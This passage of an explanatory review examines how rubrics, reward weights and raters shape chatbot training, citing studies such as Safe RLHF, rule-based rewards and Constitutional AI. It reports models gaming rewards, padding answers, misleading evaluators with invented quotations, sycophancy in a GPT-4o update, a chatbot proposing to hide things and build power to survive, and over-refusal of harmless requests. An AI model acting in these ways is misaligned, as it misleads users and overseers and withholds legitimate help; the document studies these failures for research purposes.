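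The rating task made this worse. Raters had picked the more *harmful* of two answers, so the chatbot learned what to avoid but not how to reply well to a dangerous request. The researchers wanted it to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, a change that wouldn't appear in any rubric.

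### Three ways to combine scores

Meta used a switch. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of chatbots, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a single model struggled to do well on both. The reward for an answer was:

```
safety score         if the prompt has a safety tag,
                     or if the safety score is below 0.15
helpfulness score    in all other cases
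```

Meta then rescaled this number and, like OpenAI, subtracted a penalty for drift.

On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward. On any other prompt, the reward depends only on helpfulness unless the safety score is below 0.15, in which case it depends only on safety. For example, an answer to an untagged prompt that scores 0.9 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.9 before rescaling if its safety score is 0.16, but 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. In Meta's tests, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. Raising it would catch more of them but also penalise more harmless answers.

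Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a limit on harm instead, an approach that Ji and colleagues later extended to questions about images. One model predicts a helpfulness reward and another predicts a harm cost, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. Training then solves this problem:

```
maximise      average reward
subject to    average cost + d <= 0
```

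The developer sets the limit on average harm by choosing *d*, and a higher value makes the limit stricter. The chatbot trains on the reward minus the harm score multiplied by a weight, λ. During training, λ rises when average harm is over the limit and falls when it is under.

The researchers compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Weights of 5 or more made the answers less harmful but also less helpful, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable weight. The criteria were the same in every run, so this is good evidence that the weights themselves affect a model's behaviour.

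The researchers' headline result was a fall in the share of harmful answers on their test prompts, from 53.08% to 2.45% after three rounds of training. This improvement can't all be attributed to the limit on harm, because each round also added new ratings, and from the second round on, the researchers added prompts that had exposed weaknesses in the previous version.

A limit on *average* harm also permits occasional serious failures. Four answers with harm scores of −3, −3, −3 and 8 average −0.25, which satisfies the limit when *d* is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the finished model stays within the limit, and proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, which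 constrains the whole distribution of harm, not just its average.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether it helps to ask raters about helpfulness and safety separately. For each pair of answers from the first round, they collected one overall preference instead of a preference on each criterion. Raters agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The chatbot trained on overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Part of that gap may come from Safe RLHF's limit on harm, which could not be applied with overall preferences alone.

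Nvidia used a weighted sum. To train chatbots with its 70-billion-parameter reward model, *HelpSteer2* combined three of the five ratings:

```
0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence
```

When Nvidia tested the same reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of how well reward models tell good answers from bad ones, it also gave complexity a weight of 0.55 and verbosity a weight of −0.4. The negative weight means that a wordier answer loses points if its other scores are equal. These two extra terms can change which answer wins, as in this invented example:

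| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Training score | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6.80 | 6.30 |
| Short | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6.15 | 6.45 |

Someone who saw only the benchmark weights would wrongly conclude that Nvidia had trained its chatbots to be brief.

Nvidia chose its weights by searching for those that worked best on the RewardBench benchmark, so correctness came to outweigh helpfulness without anyone having to decide that it should. Although correctness had the largest weight, one chatbot trained on the weighted score fell from 0.603 to 0.563 on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of factual accuracy. Nvidia suspects that its training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions.

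### Breaking a policy into yes/no statements

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested whether more precise criteria would better balance safety and usefulness. They began with a policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The policy assigned each kind of request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a more empathetic refusal, or compliance.

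They then broke the policy into statements that a model judge could mark true or false, such as "Response contains a short apology" or a statement that the answer criticises the user's values. Rules ranked the combinations. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a short and polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above an answer with disallowed content. The total reward was:

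```
helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability that each statement is true)
```

A simple fitting procedure chose the weights so that the total reward ranked example answers as the policy required. The method needed only 518 human-labelled answers, all used to tune the judge's prompts.

For comparison, OpenAI trained another model on ratings from people who had worked with similar safety instructions for months. Their guidelines were detailed: a perfect refusal should get 7, a wordy one less, and an answer with disallowed content 1. Researchers then judged the finished models' answers without knowing which model had written them:

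| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with rule-based rewards had the highest combined score, which gives equal weight to avoiding harm and avoiding needless refusals. A company that cared much more about avoiding harm could reasonably prefer the model trained on human ratings. The test was fairly small, with 70 requests that called for a refusal and 283 that didn't.

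The first version trained on human ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation, though the guidelines didn't ask for this. The data contained too few low ratings for refusals of harmless requests, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing could be wrong. OpenAI had to fix the data before making the comparison. In another case, raters judging replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help people elsewhere.

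Besides changing the wording of the criteria, the experiment replaced human raters with a model judge and added machine-written examples of ideal answers. A narrower comparison is more informative about the rules themselves. When Mu and colleagues added the rules to the reward model trained on human safety ratings, needless refusals fell by 16%.

The same rules could also produce different behaviour, depending on the judge model and the mix of training prompts. The smallest judge marked 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%, and chatbots trained with larger judges refused fewer harmless requests. Changing the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts also shifted the balance between safety and needless refusals. OpenAI released the judge's prompts from this experiment, but they cover a simplified policy that the company wrote as an example.

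### One principle or many

At the other extreme, a developer could replace a detailed list with a single broad aim. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried this at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They first used Constitutional AI to train a reward model on specific principles against five unwanted traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. They then repeated the process with principles based only on which answer was best for humanity.

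In this part of the experiment, both reward models learned from the same questions and pairs of answers, and the same model judged those pairs, so only the principles differed.

The "best for humanity" reward model was slightly worse overall than the specific one at spotting unwanted traits, though it came close on some of them. It was weakest at spotting an AI's insistence on having its own identity, where it scored the safer answer higher only about 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. The broad principle worked well only in their largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

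The researchers then trained three chatbots from the same starting point and asked each what it would do to protect something essential to its survival. The chatbot trained with ordinary Constitutional AI suggested hiding it, making alliances and building up its own power. The one trained on the good of humanity and on helpfulness data said it wouldn't deceive or harm anyone to ensure its survival. The one trained on the good of humanity without helpfulness data said it was not designed to advise on such matters and recommended asking human experts.

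The principles alone don't explain the contrast between the first two chatbots, because their reward models had also learned from different questions. The difference between the second and third has more to do with the missing helpfulness data. After about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, the third chatbot became increasingly evasive, much like Anthropic's early chatbots in 2022.

Whether the evasive chatbot was safer depended on the criterion. It was the least harmful of the three chatbots on an automated score for harmful content. But human raters, who were told to penalise evasiveness when both answers were harmless, gave it worse harmlessness scores. A company could honestly report either result as "harmlessness".

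A single broad principle would be the easiest rubric to publish but perhaps the least informative. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that such a principle leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of AI alignment, adds that the model will interpret "good for humanity" using its training data, and may favour the perspectives best represented there in ways that are hard to detect before release.

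### Principles chosen by the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) tested what happens when members of the public write the principles. About 1,100 US adults voted on statements about how AI should behave and submitted 275 of their own. The researchers sorted participants into two groups with different opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72, just below the effective cutoff of 0.723. This method favours principles that both groups accept over those with strong support in only one.

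The researchers trained one model on the resulting public constitution and another on principles Anthropic had already published, using the same training data, settings and random seeds. About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped, but the public list put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

The standard and public models were about equally good at mathematics and language understanding, and raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the standard model led by 22 Elo points, which means winning about 53% of comparisons, and the lead was only just statistically significant. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

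Other differences were easier to see in individual answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Yet the public model seemed to decline political questions more often. The researchers think both tendencies reflect the public's emphasis on objectivity, which favours giving the scientific consensus on factual questions and saying nothing on matters of opinion. That explanation is plausible. However, they chose some prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often users would notice one.

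Because the whole list changed, the experiment can't show which principle caused which result. The public model's bias fell comparatively far in the disability category, and its constitution includes a principle favouring answers that are accessible to people with disabilities. To test whether that principle caused the drop, the researchers would have had to train another model without it.

### Training on rubrics

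The rule for combining scores matters more when rubrics are written for individual prompts, because a single answer may be scored on a dozen criteria. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics that an Essential criterion is one whose "omission invalidates the response". But they combine scores with a weighted sum, so an answer that fails an Essential criterion can still earn most of the points, as in the earlier example.

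*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how scoring answers by a weighted sum of criteria can make medical advice worse. A chatbot can miss the one decision that matters and recover the points by adding advice nobody requested. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. As training continued, the chatbot met more of its rubric's criteria, but judged by separate criteria written by physicians, its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's. The paper proposes keeping the content of the criteria but grouping them into a few broader dimensions before scoring, so that many minor points can't so easily offset a serious omission.

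Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from exam testing. An exam question that nearly every student gets right is little help in identifying the best students, and the same applies to a criterion that nearly every answer meets. Their method estimates an answer's quality from which criteria it meets and how well each criterion separates the current answers. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored an average of 1.7 points higher across four sets of tasks when trained with this method than with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The improvement is modest, and the method makes it even harder to tell from the points printed in a rubric how much each criterion counts.

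Even a simple rubric reward can quickly improve a small model. *Autorubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on prompts with several instructions each, using an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria per prompt. The number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the average answer became a third shorter. The training score peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined.

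It is less clear how these results compare with those from ordinary reward models. *Autorubric*'s figures compare the model with itself before training, and the 1.7-point gain is over another reinforcement learning method. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) does claim an advantage over reward models. Its method breaks each instruction into easily verified requirements that each cover one point, partly because rewarding a bad answer tends to do more damage than failing to reward a good one. In early runs, however, some chatbots earned points by outlining an answer instead of writing it. OpenAI's 2024 experiment is a useful comparison because it includes a model trained on human ratings, although it covers only safety and refusals.

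Rubrics also work alongside automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes research that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either type of reward alone.

### Changing a single criterion

A criterion may have no effect on many of the prompts to which it nominally applies. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) gives the example of "citing primary sources", which is noise when the user wants a short story. Its method tests a criterion on each prompt before training. It divides the model's answers into those that meet the criterion and those that violate it, then has an evaluator judge their quality without seeing the criterion. The method discards the prompt-criterion pair if the two groups don't differ measurably in quality or if either group has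 fewer than two answers.

Dropping criteria that don't affect a blind evaluator's ratings avoids wasted training, but it could also remove criteria whose importance is hard to see. For example, the evaluator might rate an answer with an invented citation as highly as one with a real citation. The developer could then publish a rubric that forbids invented citations, even though the rule had no influence on training for that prompt.

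There is good evidence that changing one line of a rubric can change a model judge's preferences. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) gave a judge three versions of a rubric: the original, one that reworded a criterion but kept its meaning, and one that changed the criterion to favour a chosen answer. The reworded version served as a control, since any new wording might affect a language model. Changing the criterion's meaning shifted the judge's preference in the intended direction. The experiment didn't train a chatbot on the judge's new preferences, so it doesn't show how the change would affect a chatbot's behaviour.

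*RubricOpt* (2026) did train chatbots, and found a much weaker effect. It trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same preference data. Each run added the text of a different criterion to the same fifth of the examples, and the two texts were almost the same length. The two models differed on one measure, the share of multi-step reasoning problems solved in at least one of four attempts. Adding one of the criteria made no difference on any of the four benchmarks.

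This is a clean test, but it probably understates how much a rubric can change a model's behaviour. The model was small, training lasted only 150 steps, and the criterion was extra text in the training examples, so it didn't change which answers were marked as preferred. A more direct test would have the same raters judge the same answers under two rubrics that differ by one line, then train a chatbot on each set of ratings. Of the experiments with human raters described here, Dai and colleagues' comparison of separate and overall preferences comes closest, but it changed the whole question that raters answered. AI companies already have the rubrics, raters and models to run the more direct test.

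## What do models learn when the criteria miss something?

Models learn whatever raises their scores, including habits nobody asked for. A rubric describes a good answer incompletely, and the people or models that apply it have their own preferences. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model's scores keep rising but its answers stop improving or get worse.

It happens gradually:

1. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, which differ by chance in length, tone and wording.
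2. One of these incidental traits tends to go with higher scores, perhaps because the rubric doesn't mention it and the grader happens to like it.
3. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, along with the trait.
4. The next batch of answers has more of the trait, and the process repeats until something in the reward pushes back.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express a model judge's score as a sum:

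```
score = true quality + effect of the judge's biases + random error
```

Reward hacking happens when training increases the second term while the first stalls or falls. Developers normally see only the total, so they can't tell which term is growing.

In one unusually clear case, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to its training. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that OpenAI compared training answers that mentioned such creatures with answers that didn't, and found that one reward signal scored answers with creatures higher than otherwise similar ones. The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

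OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that mentions of goblins became more common again in that model. These mentions are harmless and easy to search for, but most of the traits researchers have studied are harder to spot.

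### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained small Llama models on three datasets: raters' choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and artificially generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). They then grouped answers by length and checked how much the reward had risen within each group. They also trained models on a reward that depended only on length.

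| Dataset | Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after normal RLHF | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the same model before RLHF, as judged by language models rather than humans. Those judges may favour long answers, but this doesn't explain the whole result. When the researchers picked the longest of the original model's eight answers to each WebGPT question, the answers were longer than those from length-only training but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

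The data showed only a slight preference for length, with the longer answer preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs. The reward models exaggerated this preference, and their scores had correlations with length of 0.55 to 0.72. They learned little from most pairs and seem to have relied on a small number of easy ones where the longer answer was the preferred one. A mild preference for longer answers among raters can therefore become a strong one in the reward model.

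No remedy worked on all three datasets. Balancing the data by length clearly worked on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat those from normal RLHF 57% of the time. On RLCD it barely reduced the reward model's correlation with length, and on WebGPT it left the reward model only slightly better than chance at predicting preferences. Subtracting points for length caused training to fail on two of the three.

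Later models have had the same problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found that answers also became much longer when a model judge scored them against detailed rubrics. The answers contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

### Confident mistakes

Raters are worse at noticing errors in answers that sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave chatbots hidden instructions to respond in different tones, such as "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Raters then marked each answer for errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

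| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in assertive answers, but the raters thought those answers had the fewest. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, and they weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But chance is very unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference for assertive answers.

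The raters had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, so the rubric did cover factual accuracy. They still missed most of the errors.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), so training on such scores could easily encourage it. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same level of perceived quality. This is weak evidence, because the two models differed in many other ways. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current models.

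If tone can hide errors, training might teach models to hide them better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues appeared to show this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people accepted far more of their wrong answers. For the stories, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Some models invented quotations and statistics to support a wrong answer, and others wrote tangled programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

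In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to 482, which left too little information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it couldn't check whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and the chatbot couldn't learn to give correct ones.

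Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model that could fit the full story, gave the full story to the reward model too, and had the newer model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of a realistic evaluation, but Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention that the information was limited.

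The critique is convincing for the story experiments. They show what a model may learn when its grader cannot check the answer, a much narrower finding than the title suggests. The programming result is more reliable but still not sound, because the training program also cut off about a third of the problems. Chandna and colleagues accept the general worry and say it has already come true in real products that train on users' feedback.

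### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* has been studied more than any other trait here. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of those choices, but the effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

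The researchers next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it messages from users with a mistaken belief, together with one answer that agreed and one that corrected the mistake. It scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts.

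The same reward model selected less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation.

Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on Claude 2. The model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But it was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

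*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the question using three preference datasets and a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A rater who prefers "yes, that's correct" when the user is correct isn't teaching flattery. These results make human preference data look less harmful than the 2023 study suggested, but not safe, because the length experiments show that a slight bias in the data can become a strong one in the reward.

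### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

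OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It presented thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary way of teaching models to apply the Model Spec, and didn't mention any change in how they were used.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was much more informative. The update had added a reward signal based on users' ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy just as the primary one lost influence.

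This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. It also didn't describe the primary signal or give any weights. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, welcomed the account but called using thumbs-up data "risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used, so they were poorly suited to revealing problems with that reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results from users, a decision it later described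 as wrong.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each launch
- treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good
- give more weight to testers' impressions
- let some users try new versions early
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations
- give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback.

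It also later told its raters to penalise sycophancy, as the Project Lily documents show.

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update, and OpenAI lists agreement with the Spec among the things it considers when choosing reward signals. The published aim seems to have been sincere, but a careful reader would have predicted the opposite of how ChatGPT behaved that weekend. The relevant changes were a new reward signal and less weight on an older one, and the public learned of neither until after OpenAI had withdrawn the model.

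### Learning to satisfy a model judge

Rubrics with separate criteria make exploitation easier to measure, because a better judge can recheck each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap but often wrong, and in others it was the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then rechecked the answers at regular intervals, without influencing the training.

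The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met:

```
exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three checkers reject
                    / weight of all new credits
```

| Judge used in training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

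By the end, the model was mostly learning from the weak judge how to get credit it didn't deserve. These figures are probably too low, since one dissenting checker was enough for a credit to count as legitimate. Larger versions, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

About a third of the undeserved credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion requires a drug's name and its maximum dose, the judge might accept the name alone. Judges also gave credit for things an answer only implied, or for covering roughly the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

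The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end of training, so a developer watching them would not have noticed the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper way to detect it than running three expensive checkers. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In every run, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the checkers' scores peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide roughly when to stop.

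Even with an accurate judge, training on medical questions improved answers by the rubric's standards but made them worse in other respects. The three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged the answers without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

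This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Under 9% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. A model can gain points under such a rubric by adding material, and it loses little if some of it is wrong. The medical chatbot that buried its advice to call 911, described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, had learned something similar.

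Mahmoud and colleagues describe this only as a correlation. They didn't train on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away, and they ran each configuration only once. The checkers are language models, and their verdicts without a rubric may partly reflect a bias against long answers.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues planted the flaw themselves. They gave the judge a hidden bias toward one trait, such as certain words, a particular format, or self-praise, and added a bonus to the reward whenever the trait appeared. Because they kept the ordinary score separate, they could see when the model began optimizing for the bonus, which happened in six of eight runs.

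On an instruction-following dataset, the model began exploiting the favoured words after 116 steps, the format after 301 and self-praise after 478. It exploited a trait sooner if good answers already tended to have it, probably because training would have reinforced that trait anyway. This makes detection harder, because the traits that spread fastest are the ones that look most like quality.

On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with an unmodified judge. Training with the judge that favored self-praise lowered its score to 36.1, well below its starting score. Some of the affected models hardly declined on Arena-Hard, a general test of chatbots, so a developer relying on that test might not have noticed the damage.

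### What reduces the problem

A better judge helped most in these studies, but weak judges remain common, partly because they cost less to run. *Rubric dropout* is a cheaper, partial fix. At each training step, it ignores a random selection of the rubric's criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the score less reliably. With models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) improved scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on the hard version of HealthBench and up to 7% on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions. Ignoring 30–50% of the criteria worked best.

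Developers can also update the criteria during training, since a rubric written in advance can't anticipate every habit the chatbot will pick up. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, a model keeps revising the rubric. But *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such updates respond only to behaviour the chatbot has already shown. Before training starts, its own method simulates how the chatbot could exploit the rubric and repairs the rubric accordingly. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing updated rubrics and more criteria against bad content, though they tried neither.

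### Is it the criteria or the measurement?

One could argue, with good reason, that all of these are failures of measurement that no wording of the criteria would have prevented. Hosking and colleagues' raters had clear instructions to check facts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak and strong judges used the same kind of rubrics, but the strong judge's more accurate ratings cut the loss of overall quality by more than half, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

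But the remaining damage seems to have come largely from what the rubrics left out, and there is some evidence that adding it helps. A single request for truthfulness made Anthropic's reward model less sycophantic. When Hosking and colleagues had raters check for specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores reflected almost all of those errors more closely. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe earlier work in which models learned to fool the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers, and the researchers responded by adding criteria against the practice.

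Someone has to notice a model's bad habit before they can reword the criteria to discourage it. Even if a rubric lists the facts an answer should contain, nobody can list every way the answer might mislead. Better wording is therefore more useful for stopping known exploits than for preventing new ones.

The GPT-4o update doesn't fit the reply, because a thumbs-up has no written criteria to improve. The ratings may have measured quite accurately what users liked at that moment. OpenAI's mistake was giving them too much weight.

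## How much can outsiders work out without seeing the rubric?

Singhal and colleagues used public datasets to show that raters preferred long answers, without needing the raters' instructions. Researchers who have preference data or a reward model can therefore work out much of what the graders rewarded, even when the rubric is private. But the leading labs release neither for their current chatbots, so outsiders have to rely on published policies and the chatbots' answers. These show what a chatbot does but rarely why.

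### Principles from preference data

Constitutional AI starts with written principles and uses them to choose between answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with the choices and look for principles that would reproduce them. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model sees two answers and the rater's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
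2. The algorithm groups similar principles together.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A model applies each of these principles to every pair and reports whether it favours the first answer, the second or neither.
5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help to predict the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong.

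The researchers first tried this on 30 artificial pairs that followed three known rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered principles often closely matched the rules.

A harder test used real human choices between chatbot answers but reversed them all, so that a model's default judgments would usually be wrong. On pairs that the algorithm hadn't seen, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without the recovered principles and 66% of the time with them. The short list of principles still left about a third of the choices unexplained.

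Findeis and colleagues warn that several different lists of principles may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle can match raters' choices without being the reason for them. For example, raters who value thoroughness and raters who just like long answers could make very similar choices.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert both answers in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using about four features from a set of 32. A language model names each feature, for example "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. The researchers discard the name unless another model can use it alone to label new pairs reasonably well. Finally, a regression estimates how much each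 feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

Across seven public datasets, these features predicted raters' choices better than chance, with an improvement on average 67% as large as a trained reward model's. In one dataset, raters also explained their choices in writing. Their explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

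The most convincing evidence that the method finds features that affect training came from changing the data. On LMArena, a public site where people vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request reduced an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and its other abilities didn't suffer.

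Of the seven datasets, Anthropic's from 2022 is especially useful because part of the raters' instructions is also public. Movva and colleagues found that raters were 14 points less likely to choose answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, and 7 points more likely to choose answers that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question. Yet Anthropic's notes from 2021 define "helpful" as including asking for necessary details, and in its instructions, Anthropic praises an assistant for admitting that it can't look up a flight price. Perhaps many of the clarifying questions in the data were unnecessary, but someone who treated the recovered preferences as the written criteria would still get this part of the rubric wrong.

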